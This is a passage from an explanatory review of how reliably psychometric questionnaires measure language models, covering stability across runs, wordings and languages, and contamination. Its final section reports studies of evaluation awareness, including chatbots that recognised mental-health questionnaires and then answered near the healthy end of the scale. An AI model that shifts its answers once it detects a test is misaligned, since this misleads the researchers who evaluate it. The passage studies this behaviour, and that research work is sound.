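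*Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) used a test for people who may have to counsel someone at risk of suicide. It has 24 remarks by patients, each with two possible replies, and the respondent rates every reply from -3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). Three researchers ran the test from separate accounts in June and July 2024, and the paper does not report a temperature. Across the 48 ratings, the average correlation between runs was .99 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, .98 for ChatGPT-4o and .73 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

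ChatGPT-4o's ratings of the replies were highly repeatable but also consistently too generous, at 0.86 points more favourable than those of expert suicidologists. A model that gives repeatable opinions about counsellors' replies may still describe its own personality differently from run to run, which neither study tested.

### Model size, reasoning and conversation history

The most pessimistic results come from Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference on AI. They gave the BFI and a 27-item questionnaire on dark traits to 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered the items in 250 random orders at temperature 0. The items came one at a time, with all earlier questions and answers kept in the conversation.

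Larger models varied less, yet even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 for single items. A model that answers 4 in 90% of runs and 5 in the other 10% has a standard deviation of 0.3, which is fairly consistent, although an average of this size could also hide a few items that vary widely. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour, but these figures are weak support for that conclusion. They also acknowledge that larger models may vary less partly because of a ceiling effect, since their answers were more extreme and a 5 can't go any higher.

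Other studies have mostly also found that small models are noisier. When Plisiecki and colleagues gave their questionnaire to 206 open-weight models, many of them small, two repeated items correlated at only .25 and .49. The two least consistent models in Tian's study had 3.8 billion and 8 billion parameters, but a model with 2 billion was more consistent than either. Bodroža and colleagues speculate that having fewer parameters made Llama 3 and GPT-4o more stable. Their study can't test this because its seven models differed in too many other ways, and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4o.

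Tosato and colleagues found that models' answers generally varied more with *reasoning*, in which a model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. They compared models with reasoning switched on and off, and one family at three levels of effort, all at temperature 0.6. Yet with reasoning, most of the models whose probabilities were available became more certain of the answer they gave.

The researchers attribute the variation in answers to the model writing a different justification in each run. Once the model has written its justification, one answer is almost certain, so most of the randomness comes from the justification. Anyone who reads the answer probabilities from a single run of a reasoning model could therefore badly underestimate how much the answer varies between runs.

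Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation increased the variation in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and reduced it in the four larger ones. The researchers used reworded items for this comparison because reordering has no effect at temperature 0 if each item starts a fresh conversation. For the same reason, their main results measure how item order affects the answers, not test-retest stability in the strict sense.

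### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies measured quite different things:

| Study | Interval | Temperature | Single answers | Scores or averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodroža and colleagues | 5 days | Predefined settings | ICC from about 0 to 1, across items | BFI-2 scores changed by 0 to 0.75 points |
| Plisiecki and colleagues, 50 models | Same data collection | 1.0 | r = .55, across models | r = .915 |
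| Plisiecki and colleagues, 41 models | About 8 months | 1.0 | r = .56, across models | r = .93 |
| Tian | One week; 3 months for averages | 0.7 | Median ICC = .93, across prompts | r = .98 |
| McBain and colleagues | Up to 2 months | Not reported | r = .73 to .99, across items | Not reported |
| Tosato and colleagues | Same experiment, items reordered | 0 | Standard deviation above 0.3, even in large models | Not comparable |

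Much of the conflict between these results arises because their coefficients compare different things. The ICC for a single answer was .93 in Tian's study, which compares different prompts within one model, and .56 in the eight-month retest, which compares different models on one item. Ratings spread widely when prompts ask about both human creativity and the intrinsic worth of an AI system, whereas chatbots tend to give more similar answers to the same personality item. Equally noisy answers can therefore produce different coefficients. With a noise variance of 0.2 in both cases, a variance of 2.66 between prompts gives an ICC of .93, and a variance of 0.25 between models gives .56.

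The exact-agreement figures also aren't directly comparable. In the 50-model archive, 70.5% is the share of answer pairs that matched. Tian's 71% is the share of prompts for which all five or eight answers matched, which is much harder to achieve.

Temperature can't fully explain the difference, since scales were stable in the retest at 1.0 and items were unstable in the reordering experiment at 0. The context also matters. Plisiecki and colleagues started a new conversation for every item, whereas Tosato and colleagues changed the text before an item each time they changed the order.

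A scale score can be stable even when single items have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the items varied independently between runs, the average of eight extraversion items would have a standard deviation of about 0.1. But they may well not be independent in one long conversation, because an early answer can shift many later ones in the same direction.

Even after these allowances, some of the instability is real. The jumps in GPT-4's self-consciousness and Mixtral's narcissism were changes in scale scores, so they remain whichever coefficient is used. But the models were pretending to be an unspecified human, so the jumps are weak evidence about how consistently the same models describe themselves.

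### What one run can support

A single run of a long scale is usually enough to place a model roughly among others. If scores follow a normal distribution, a retest correlation of .93 means that two models picked at random would swap places on a retest 12% of the time. For a single item with a correlation of .56, they would swap 31% of the time. Models with nearly equal scores swap much more often, so one run isn't enough to rank them.

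One run before an update and one after it provide only weak evidence of a change. If repeated runs correlate at .93, noise alone would often change a model's score by a third of the standard deviation between models. Noise would produce a change smaller than about three quarters of that standard deviation 95% of the time, so a change would need to be larger than that to stand out, and probably larger still for a small model.

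Cut-offs can also make results unreliable, because a small change in score can change the label. Bodroža and colleagues call a score high if it is more than one standard deviation above the human average, which for BFI-2 agreeableness means above 4.32. Llama 3 counted as high with an average of 4.33, while GPT-4o, at 4.30, did not. That gap of 0.03 points is much smaller than the change in GPT-4o's score between the two days, which was about 0.25 points. For the same reason, a Myers-Briggs type from one run is of little use unless the researcher reports how far the model scored from the midpoint of each scale.

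A single quoted answer, such as a chatbot's agreement that it often feels anxious, is the weakest evidence. Running the item five times and averaging the answers would take very little effort and raise a reliability of .56 to about .86. But if the item is part of a long conversation, the researcher should also shuffle the order of the questions between runs. Otherwise every run will contain the same order effect, and the average will look more dependable than it is.

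## Stability when wording, order or answer format changes

Repeating the same prompt shows how much a model's score varies by chance, but not how much it depends on that particular prompt. A model that tends to pick the first answer option, or to reject items containing a certain word, will show the same tendency in every run. To measure how much the prompt affects the score, researchers have to vary the wording, order or answer format while asking the same thing.

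### Parallel forms

*Parallel forms* are versions of an instrument that measure the same trait with different wording. In the strict sense of classical test theory, two forms are parallel if every respondent has the same true score on both and the errors are equally large and unrelated. Only the true scores then make the two sets of scores vary together, so:

correlation between forms = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores = reliability

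A stable reaction to the wording of one item adds to the agreement between a test and its retest, because the wording is the same both times. In a comparison of two differently worded forms, that reaction counts as error, as it does in Cronbach's alpha. Correlations between forms are therefore usually lower than retest correlations.

Researchers have tested six main kinds of change, most of which alter only part of the questionnaire or prompt:

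| Change | Example | Consistent response |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Is talkative" becomes "Talks a lot" | Same answer |
| Negation | "Is talkative" becomes "Is not talkative" | Opposite answer |
| Item order | Item 36 comes before item 1 | Same answer |
| Option order | "Agree strongly" comes first instead of last | Same answer |
| Option labels | A to E instead of 1 to 5 | Same answer |
| Language | The questionnaire is in French | Same answer |

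Researchers usually measure stability as the share of answers that stay the same across versions of a questionnaire, but this share depends on how many versions they compare. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) counts an item as stable across prompts only if three templates all produce the same answer, whereas its test of option order compares two versions. If a model gave its usual answer to each item 90% of the time and one particular alternative otherwise, regardless of wording or option order, two versions would agree on 82% of items and three versions on only 73%.

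### Early tests with yes-or-no questions

In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) turned 39 instruments into 693 statements and asked 17 models to answer "Yes" or "No" to each at temperature 0.

Some models failed when the formatting changed slightly. Adding a single space after a colon cut Falcon-7B's share of valid answers from 100% to 0%. GPT-4 was much more stable, keeping the same answer on 88% to 95% of the statements when the researchers changed punctuation, spacing or separators.

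The researchers also reversed the order of "Yes" and "No", replaced them with "True" and "False", and negated the statements. Most of the 15 models tested this way kept at least 70% of their answers when the order was reversed. On negated statements, ten models did about as well as random answers or worse. Only FLAN-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 60% on all the consistency tests, a threshold the researchers chose by looking at the results.

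Negation is the most informative of these tests because it detects a model that agrees with every statement. Such a model would score 100% for consistency when the options change order and 0% when the statements are negated.

The yes-or-no format probably exaggerates some of the instability. A model that gives "Yes" and "No" nearly equal probability can switch from "No" to "Yes" after a tiny change, while on a five-point scale its answer might only have moved from 3 to 4. Most of the models were also small by current standards, with no more than 13 billion parameters.

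*Who is ChatGPT?* (2023) cites tests in which OpenAI's models stayed reliable when researchers rephrased, reordered or translated the questions. Dong and colleagues describe a test of this kind with 2,500 combinations of instructions, item wordings, languages, labels and orders. But *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) reports that three equivalent prompts gave the same model significantly different personality scores. These findings can both be true, because even a small difference is statistically significant when there are enough answers.

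### Prompt templates and languages

In Tian's study, seven models rated humans and AI systems on eight qualities, with four prompt templates per quality in both English and Chinese. The differences between human and AI ratings were more consistent across repeated answers than across templates or languages. They correlated at .98 between two halves of the repeated answers, but at an average of .53 between templates (range .34 to .73) and at .56 between English and Chinese.

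The .98 is high partly because both halves contain the same templates and languages, so any effect of a particular wording appears in both. The averaging formula for the ICC better indicates how well the results would carry over to new wordings. If single templates correlate at .53, an average over four of them has a reliability of about .82.

Some of the disagreement has identifiable causes. The template that agreed least with the others also produced the most unusable replies, and its English version refers to a human as "it". The Chinese phrase used for "emotionally perceptive" is closer in meaning to "considerate". Models rated humans 2.6 points above AI systems on this quality in English but gave the two almost equal ratings in Chinese, so they may have been answering a different question in each language.

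Translation problems don't fully explain the differences between languages. Tian judged the English and Chinese wording for intrinsic worth to be equivalent, yet humans' advantage was 2.7 points in English and 1.6 in Chinese. Even within Chinese, changing "humans" to "a person" in a prompt reduced humans' advantage in creativity from 1.7 points to 0.2.

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested five models in English, Spanish and French on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online test of political views. All five scored as economically left-wing in every language, but their order changed. Compared with English, four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped places, depending on the language and on whether the score was economic or social. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on five pairs on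 average, so the English ranking was almost useless for predicting the others.

With only five models, a large change in one model's score can cause most of the swaps. All four swaps in the Spanish economic ranking came from Mistral Large, which went from furthest right to furthest left. Some models also had nearly equal scores, so their order could change by chance. The differences between languages were very similar when the researchers used machine translations instead of the official ones (correlations of .94 or higher), so the official translations are not the main cause.

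### Rephrased items and reversed options

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They rephrased the items with GPT-5 and corrected the new wording by hand. In separate tests, they reversed the answer options or changed "Your answer:" to "Your answer?". They ran each model five times at its default temperature and counted how many answers stayed the same.

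The researchers consider the models acceptably reliable when items are rephrased, but not when the options are reversed. Yet averaging their figures over the 17 models shows that the two changes altered a similar share of answers:

| Questionnaire | Same answer after rephrasing | Same answer after reversing options |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 57% | 65% |
| Racism | 62% | 62% |
| Morality | 63% | 58% |

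Jung and colleagues reached different verdicts on rephrased items and reversed options because they judged them by different standards. For rephrased items, they compared the models with 144 people in the United States who answered both versions. For reversed options, they expected almost 100% agreement because earlier research had found that the order makes little difference to people.

The human standard is lenient because a model failed only if it was inconsistent enough to be an outlier among the people, and in a normal distribution fewer than one person in 200 would be that inconsistent. Expecting 100% consistency is too strict, since at default temperatures a model may change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. Changing the punctuation gives a rough idea of this noise, and most models kept at least 75% of their answers after that change.

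Noise of that size can't explain the worst results. When the options on the sexism scale were reversed, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% of its answers and Llama 3.1 8B kept 27%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86%. A model that tends to choose by position will pick a different option when the order changes, and this seems to be a serious problem mainly in some smaller models.

*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, reports much less sensitivity to option order. Models' average scores with the normal and reversed orders correlated at .93 for closed questions and .73 for open-ended ones, and the overall mean moved by only 0.03 for both types. But these scores are averages over many questions, and *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) points out that order effects in opposite directions on different items can cancel out.

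### Three forms of one questionnaire

The best evidence that a score can survive rewording comes from Plisiecki and colleagues' retest of 41 models. Besides the original items, they gave the models two other forms of their scales for distress and for warmth and meaning. One form paraphrased each item. The other replaced it with a new statement about the same aspect of the trait. One item, for example, had these versions:

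- Original: "It's hard for me to find the words to describe what I'm thinking."
- Paraphrase: "I struggle to put my thoughts into words."
- New item: a statement that the respondent often "can't give a clear answer" to questions about their thoughts.

The paraphrases and new items also used a uniform seven-point answer scale, while the original items kept their various scales. Even so, scores for the same trait correlated at .84 across forms, not far below the .93 for the original items repeated after eight months. Scores for different traits correlated at only .27.

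That contrast suggests that the forms don't agree only because some models agree with almost everything. If they did, the distress and warmth scales should also correlate strongly with each other. This tendency, called acquiescence, probably still contributes to the .84 correlation, since most items in every form are positively worded and the distress scores correlated at .44 to .64 with a separate index of acquiescence.

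Only 54% of the new items written for the warmth scale grouped with that scale in a statistical analysis, compared with 96% of the paraphrases. Plisiecki and colleagues also found that warmth items stopped working when they described functions ("I process...") instead of experiences. A model may therefore respond differently to two statements that look equivalent to a researcher.

Changing the instructions could affect scores more than changing the items. With a prompt about models' "functional analogs" of human states, distress scores correlated at .60 with those from the ordinary prompt, and warmth scores at .43. The two prompts arguably pose different questions, but studies meant to measure how a model describes itself could easily use either.

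A statistic for single items was far less robust than the scale scores. It is a ratio of two variances:

variance ratio = variance between models answering as themselves / variance between models simulating a human

If the variance across models for an item is 0.12 when they describe themselves and 0.04 when they describe a typical person, the ratio is 3. Plisiecki and colleagues calculated this ratio for each item and correlated the log-transformed ratios with those from their earlier study. The correlation was .54 for identical text, .39 for paraphrases and .11 for new items.

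Because single answers are noisy, the correlation could not be much higher than .54. The paraphrases reached about 70% of that maximum and the new items about 20%. With roughly 60 items, the new items' correlation of .11 is hard to distinguish from zero. These correlations are calculated across items and the .84 across models, so the same models can score high on distress in all three forms even though the statements on which they differ most depend on the wording.

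### Are people just as sensitive?

One objection to all these tests is that people's answers also depend on wording. When items were rephrased, most models in Jung and colleagues' study stayed within the human range, though the threshold was lenient. But *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports that people's answers were highly stable across original and altered questionnaires, while models' answers were volatile. It is therefore unclear how much more sensitive models are than people.

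Even if models and people were equally sensitive to wording, the same wording effects could make rankings of models much less reliable than rankings of people, because models often differ less from one another. Differences in how respondents react to wording lower the correlation between forms, just as noise between runs lowers the ICC. If these reactions have a variance of 0.10 in both groups, the correlation is .83 for people whose true scores have a variance of 0.50, but .33 for models whose true scores have a variance of 0.05.

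The political study by Levy Yeyati and colleagues comes close to this situation. The five models' economic scores in English spanned only 1.4 points. The researchers reworded the questionnaire by machine-translating it into German and back, and four models' scores rose by 0.9 to 2.5 points. They collected the two sets of answers separately, so the rewording may not explain the whole change. Yet each model's answers to the original and reworded statements correlated at .81 to .95, which on its own would have suggested that the answers were stable.

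In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared how much models' answers depended on the prompt's form with how much they depended on differences that a questionnaire is supposed to detect. To create those differences, they gave 13 small open models five *personas*, which are descriptions of people to play. They used five versions each of the persona's wording, the instructions, the item and the option symbols, which made 625 equivalent prompts for every BFI item and persona.

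Between two equivalent prompts, the distribution of a model's answers moved by about half a point to one point on average. Instructions and option symbols usually had more effect than the wording of the items. To compare these effects with those of the persona, the researchers calculated:

artifact share = variation explained by the four prompt features / (variation explained by those features + variation explained by the persona)

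If the four features explain 30% of the variation and the persona explains 20%, the artifact share is 60%. The share exceeded 50% for many items, and for some even at 14 billion parameters, the largest model size tested. However, the share compares four features combined with one persona, so it would be 80% if all five explained the same amount of variation. The persona descriptions may also have included too little about personality to produce clear differences. Because no larger models were tested, the result may not apply to leading chatbots.

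### When averaging over wordings helps

Averaging over wordings works well when each model reacts to each wording in its own way, because those reactions partly cancel. If single templates correlate at .53, as in Tian's study, the averaging formula implies that about eight are needed for a reliability of .90. Repeating one template wouldn't achieve this, because every run would include that template's particular effect. Schwager and colleagues suggest averaging over all 625 prompts, but they have not tested whether the averages predict people's answers better.

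Averaging scores across paraphrases can't remove a bias that all the wordings share. Suppose a tendency to agree adds 0.4 points to a model's score, while reactions to individual wordings vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging over nine positively worded paraphrases reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, but the score is still 0.4 points too high. Adding reverse-scored or negated items would help.

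Even a well-balanced set of versions can produce a misleading average. If a model always picks the first of five options, it answers 1 to every item when the options run from 1 to 5, and 5 when they are reversed. Its average is then 3 for every item in every pair of runs, which looks like a stable, moderate personality. Only a comparison of the two orders shows that the model's answers did not depend on the items.

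Levy Yeyati and colleagues advise against averaging scores across languages for a similar reason. On the economic scale, GPT-3.5 scored -5.7 in English and -0.9 in French, so the average of -3.3 would be wrong for users of either language. Scores can be averaged across paraphrases, because the choice between them is usually arbitrary and nobody needs a separate score for each. Researchers should still report how much the scores differ between paraphrases, because the average does not show whether a model responded consistently.

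## What it means for a model to recognise a test, and how to check

A model might answer a questionnaire consistently because the questionnaire was in its training data. The BFI's items and scoring key are on public websites and in many papers, so the training data of most models probably includes them. Researchers call this *contamination*, meaning that a test's items, scoring rules or published results are in a model's training data. *Instrument recognition* is a model's ability to identify which test it is taking, or which trait an item measures.

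A model may not recognise a questionnaire that was in its training data, because models retain only part of that data. A model can also recognise the purpose of an item it has never seen, because the wording often makes the purpose obvious.

Studies of whether models are "aware" of a test look at six quite different abilities, and each needs its own check:

| Ability | How to check | What a model without it would achieve | What can be mistaken for it |
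|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a test from its name | Ask about real tests and invented ones | As good a description of the invented tests | Fluent invention, or a name that reveals the content |
| Recalling the items | Hide a key word in each item and ask for it | The same success on newly written items | Guessing the word from the rest of the sentence |
| Knowing the scoring | Ask which trait each item measures and what each answer scores | 20% of items right with five equally common traits; an average error of 1.6 points on a five-point scale | Working out the scoring from the wording |
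| Naming the test from unlabelled items | Show items without a title and ask for their source | One in ten right with ten tests to choose from | Naming the most famous test for any similar item |
| Noticing a test during a run | Read the model's reasoning, or ask it to tell tests from ordinary use | Half of all comparisons right | Reacting to a multiple-choice format |
| Using this knowledge in the answers | Compare answers to published items with answers to new items that hide their purpose | No more difference than between two sets of new items | Ordinary effects of wording |

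### What 21 models knew about four questionnaires

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) measured several of these abilities in 21 models. They used the BFI, the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40, covering ten values such as security and power), the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and the Short Dark Triad (SD-3, covering narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness). They ran each task three times at temperature 0.7.

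To test recall, a psychologist picked the most informative word in each item, and the models had to fill it in. In "I see myself as someone who is reserved", for instance, the hidden word is "reserved". The models gave the exact word 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 gave it 79%.

How well a model could do on this task by guessing is hard to estimate. Han and colleagues suggest comparing each model with the weakest of the 21 models, and report the 10th-percentile success rate, which is 16% for the BFI and 41% for the PVQ-40. GPT-5 scores 84% on the BFI, so far above 16% that the model almost certainly remembers many of the items. But the models' higher average on the PVQ-40 (57%, against 34% on the BFI) may only mean that the PVQ-40's hidden words are easier to guess.

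Newly written items would give a better baseline, since no model can have memorised them. If a model supplied 45% of the hidden words in published items and 30% in new items that were equally predictable to people, memory would probably account for the extra 15 points.

The next task was to match each item to its trait. The prompt named the questionnaire and listed its traits, so this did not test whether a model could identify the questionnaire from its items. Han and colleagues scored the matches with F1, which they calculated for each trait and then averaged:

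F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of items assigned to a trait that belong to it, and recall is the share of the trait's items that the model assigned to it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose a model assigns ten items to extraversion, including seven of the eight correct ones. Its precision is .70 and its recall is .875, so its F1 is .78. Random guessing among five traits gives an F1 of about .20, and the 21 models averaged .94.

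The models also had to state how many points each answer to an item would earn. Their average error was 0.44 points, compared with 1.60 for random scores on a five-point scale and 1.94 on a six-point scale.

A model's average error can be below the chance level even if it never applies reverse scoring. If it gives the five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points when the correct scores are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, it is wrong by 2.4 points on average. If it does this on all 16 reverse-scored BFI items and makes no mistakes on the other 28, its overall error is 16 × 2.4 / 44 = 0.87. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had this error in all three runs, so it probably ignored reverse scoring altogether.

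Finally, Han and colleagues asked models for the answer to each item that would produce the lowest, middle or highest possible score. On a five-point scale, random answers miss these targets by an average of 2, 1.2 and 2 points respectively, or 1.73 overall. GPT-5 missed by an average of 0.10 points across the four questionnaires and never missed on the BFI.

These are the averages over the four questionnaires for some of the models:

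| Model | Hidden words found | Item-to-trait F1 | Scoring error | Target-score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 40% | .98 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18% | .78 | 1.06 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 33% | .88 | 2.29 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 21 | 39% | .94 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Random guessing | Unknown | .10 to .33 | 1.60 or 1.94 | 1.73 or 2.17 |

A model that does well on one task may do badly on another. Llama 3.1 405B matched most items to the right trait, but its scoring was worse than random. On the BFI its error was 2.25, close to the 2.4 that results from scoring every item backwards, so it may have listed the points in the wrong order. GPT-4o stated the scores almost perfectly but often missed a target score. Qwen3 235B found the fewest hidden words of all 21 models but hit nearly every target, so a model can steer its score without recalling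 a questionnaire's wording.

Qwen's results also show why failing a task is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. To pick the answer that scores 5, a model has to work out what the answers score, yet Qwen did badly when asked to list those scores, perhaps because it had trouble with the form of the task. A refusal is also weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 98.5% of requests to write out a BFI item from its number, but supplied 73% of the hidden words in the same questionnaire.

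The target-score task shows only that models can steer their scores when a prompt instructs them to and states both the trait and the target. A person who had never heard of the BFI could also work out that strongly disagreeing with "is reserved" gives a high score for extraversion.

### Memory or reading comprehension?

Han and colleagues count matching items to traits as a form of memorisation, but an F1 of .94 on this task may mostly reflect reading comprehension. Anyone who knows what extraversion means can tell that the item "is talkative" measures it.

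A very simple program can often identify which trait or value a questionnaire item is meant to measure. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* used a sentence encoder, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to match each item to the trait or value with the closest definition. This was right for 77% to 81% of the items in established questionnaires. People do about as well when they sort items by reading them. *AI-Driven Classification of Personality Items* (Nunes, Peres and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which eight students classified 68% to 78% of a set of personality items correctly.

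Models' mistakes are even more informative. Nunes and colleagues had four language models sort 385 personality items in Brazilian Portuguese by trait, with three prompts each, and added a smaller model that they had trained for the task. This gave 13 classifications of each item. "I like to show off" is a reverse-scored agreeableness item because it indicates a lack of modesty, but all 13 classifications assigned it to extraversion. "I enjoy life" is a reverse-scored neuroticism item, but 12 of the 13 assigned it to extraversion.

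A model that had memorised the scoring key would get these items right, while a careful reader could easily get them wrong. The models evidently relied on the wording, which was usually enough to match an item to the right trait. Even an 8-billion-parameter Llama model sorted 86% of the items correctly when the prompt included short definitions of the traits.

These questionnaires are less widely available than the BFI, so the models may still have memorised more well-known scoring keys. Items like "I like to show off" would be a good test of this. If a model assigns such an item to its published trait despite the wording, the key was probably in its training data.

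*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* also tests whether models can recognise what an item measures when its wording contains no obvious clues. The researchers showed seven models an item and the definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measured it. Besides items from four established questionnaires, they used realistic situations, each with a possible response. One situation, about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, relates to agreeableness but doesn't mention kindness or trust.

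On the established questionnaires, F1 averaged between .69 and .83. On the realistic situations, it ranged from .05 to .11 across the models, which is no better than chance. Answering "yes" at random half the time would give about .1 on the situations and about .29 on the BFI, where correct pairings are much more common, at one in five.

We would expect this if models rely on reading, but also if they rely on memory, because the situations weren't part of a famous questionnaire. It was also unusually hard to tell from the text which trait a response was linked to. The researchers linked a response to a trait if people who scored high on the trait tended to say that the response resembled their own thinking, and such a link can exist without being visible in the text.

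A second experiment in the same paper separates the two explanations better. The researchers rewrote all 84 items of the BFI and the PVQ-40 to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. No model could have memorised the rewritten items, but F1 fell only from .85 to .68 on the BFI and from .70 to .63 on the PVQ-40. Most of the models' success therefore doesn't depend on having seen the exact items.

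Models can work out the purpose of an item by reading it, so writing new items and keeping them private helps prevent recognition only if the items also conceal what they measure. New, private items would be enough if models recognised tests only from memory.

### The item-order test

Contamination is easier to demonstrate with something that a model can't work out by reading, such as the order of the items. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test based on this idea. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so researchers can compare the probabilities it assigns to a whole questionnaire in its published order and in shuffled orders. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen it should give it a higher probability than a shuffled order only by chance.

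In the simplest version, the researcher shuffles the items m times and calculates:

p = (number of shuffled orders more probable than the published one + 1) / (m + 1)

If the published order is more probable than all 99 shuffled orders, p is 1 / 100 = .01. Smaller p-values require many more shuffles, which takes a lot of computation. Oren and colleagues therefore prefer to cut the list into consecutive blocks and shuffle the items within each. For every block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the published version. They then use a t-test to check whether the differences are reliably above zero.

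To test how sensitive the method is, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text containing ten planted sets of exam-style questions. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In further experiments, detection became reliable at around four copies.

Yamamoto, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *心理測定テストに関するLLMのメタ知識の検証* (a Japanese conference paper on what models know about psychological tests), applied the method to the IPIP-NEO, a Big Five questionnaire with 300 items. All three models they tested preferred the published order:

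| Model | p |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | .0015 |
| Llama 3 70B | .0011 |
| LLM-jp-3 13B | .0057 |

Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that all three models were trained on the IPIP-NEO. This is quite likely, since the questionnaire is free to use and widely available online, but the p-values are weaker evidence for it than they appear to be.

The researchers divided the items into only two blocks because the questionnaire is short, although Oren and colleagues found that the method works poorly with fewer than ten blocks. A t-test on two differences depends heavily on how similar they are. To get a p of .0011, the two differences must be within 1% of each other, whatever their size. That would be a strange coincidence for both Llama models, so the researchers may have calculated the t-test differently.

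Another problem is that questionnaires often arrange their items in a pattern. The BFI rotates through the five traits, so its extraversion items are numbers 1, 6, 11, 16 and so on. A model could pick up this pattern from the first few items and predict the rest more easily in the published order than in a shuffled one, even if it had never seen the BFI. Shuffling items only within the same trait would avoid this, because every version would then have the same rotation.

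Oren and colleagues also recommend running the test on a model that can't have seen the material, and used one trained only on biomedical papers. If that model also assigns a higher probability to the published order, the order itself must be responsible. Yamamoto and colleagues report no such comparison, but they note that the training data of LLM-jp-3 is public, so a direct search could show whether it contains the material.

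A positive result shows that a model has probably seen the items, but not that it can score them. Yamamoto and colleagues asked chat versions of the same three models which Big Five trait each item measures. With the five traits listed in the prompt, the models got 56%, 75% and 57% right, compared with 20% by chance. Without the list, LLM-jp-3's accuracy fell to 16%, partly because only the exact English name of the trait counted as correct.

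A negative result doesn't show that a model is free of contamination either. The method looks for the exact text in its published order, so it can miss a model that was trained on papers discussing the questionnaire but not on the questionnaire itself. It also needs the probabilities the model assigns to the items in the prompt, which companies often don't provide.

### Noticing a test and acting on it

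A model might be familiar with a questionnaire and still treat it as an ordinary conversation. It might also recognise that it is taking a test without identifying which one. Often the prompt identifies the task as a test, as La Cava and Tagarelli's BFI prompt did, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

If the prompt does not reveal that it is a test, researchers can look for signs in the model's written reasoning that it has recognised one. They need a strict definition of recognition, because a model may use the word "test" for other reasons. Under the judging instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026), a hedged remark such as "this might be a test" counts, but the word alone does not always count. This method misses cases where a model notices a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

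Researchers can also ask models to tell tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave 37 open models 500 chat conversations, some from tests and some from real use. It measured success with the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives .50. The best model, Qwen3 14B, reached .714, compared with .819 for people in earlier research. Thirteen of the 37 models were not reliably better than chance.

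Some of this success came from recognising formats. Nayan and colleagues also used prompts in which both tests and ordinary requests could look like a benchmark or like casual conversation. On these prompts, the best score fell to .622, and two models that had done fairly well before, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, dropped to about .50.

Instead of asking a model whether it recognises a test, researchers can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. A probe can also mistake a request's format for its purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a standard probe labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests once they had been rewritten in a benchmark format. After training on examples that separated format from purpose, the probe made this mistake 7.2% of the time.

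These experiments used chats and benchmark questions, not personality questionnaires. The problem is probably worse for questionnaires, because a list of statements with five answer options looks like a test whatever its purpose. A suitable comparison would be a form with the same layout that isn't a test of the model, such as a customer survey that a user wants help completing.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily act on it. When Nayan and colleagues compared different measures of test awareness across models, only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) gave mental health questionnaires to chatbots playing therapy clients. When shown a whole questionnaire at once, ChatGPT and Grok often identified it and then gave answers near the healthy end of the scale. Gemini often identified it too, but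 still reported severe symptoms.

### Why a model's own "yes" is weak evidence

Asking a model whether it knows a test is the easiest check, but an unreliable one, because models often confidently describe things they know nothing about. *PhantomBench* (2026) links this to training that encourages models to answer even when they are uncertain. It tests for the problem by asking about concepts that don't exist, and reports that models treat these much like real but rare ones. A model may therefore claim to know an obscure questionnaire when it doesn't.

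Psychologists have a similar check for people. The Overclaiming Questionnaire asks respondents which terms they know and includes some that don't exist, such as "choraline". *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that a version of GPT made no false claims in two attempts, so the researchers stopped using the questionnaire. The result is reassuring, but it is old and may not apply to the names of questionnaires, because an invented name like "Lindqvist Sociability Index" sounds much more plausible than "choraline".

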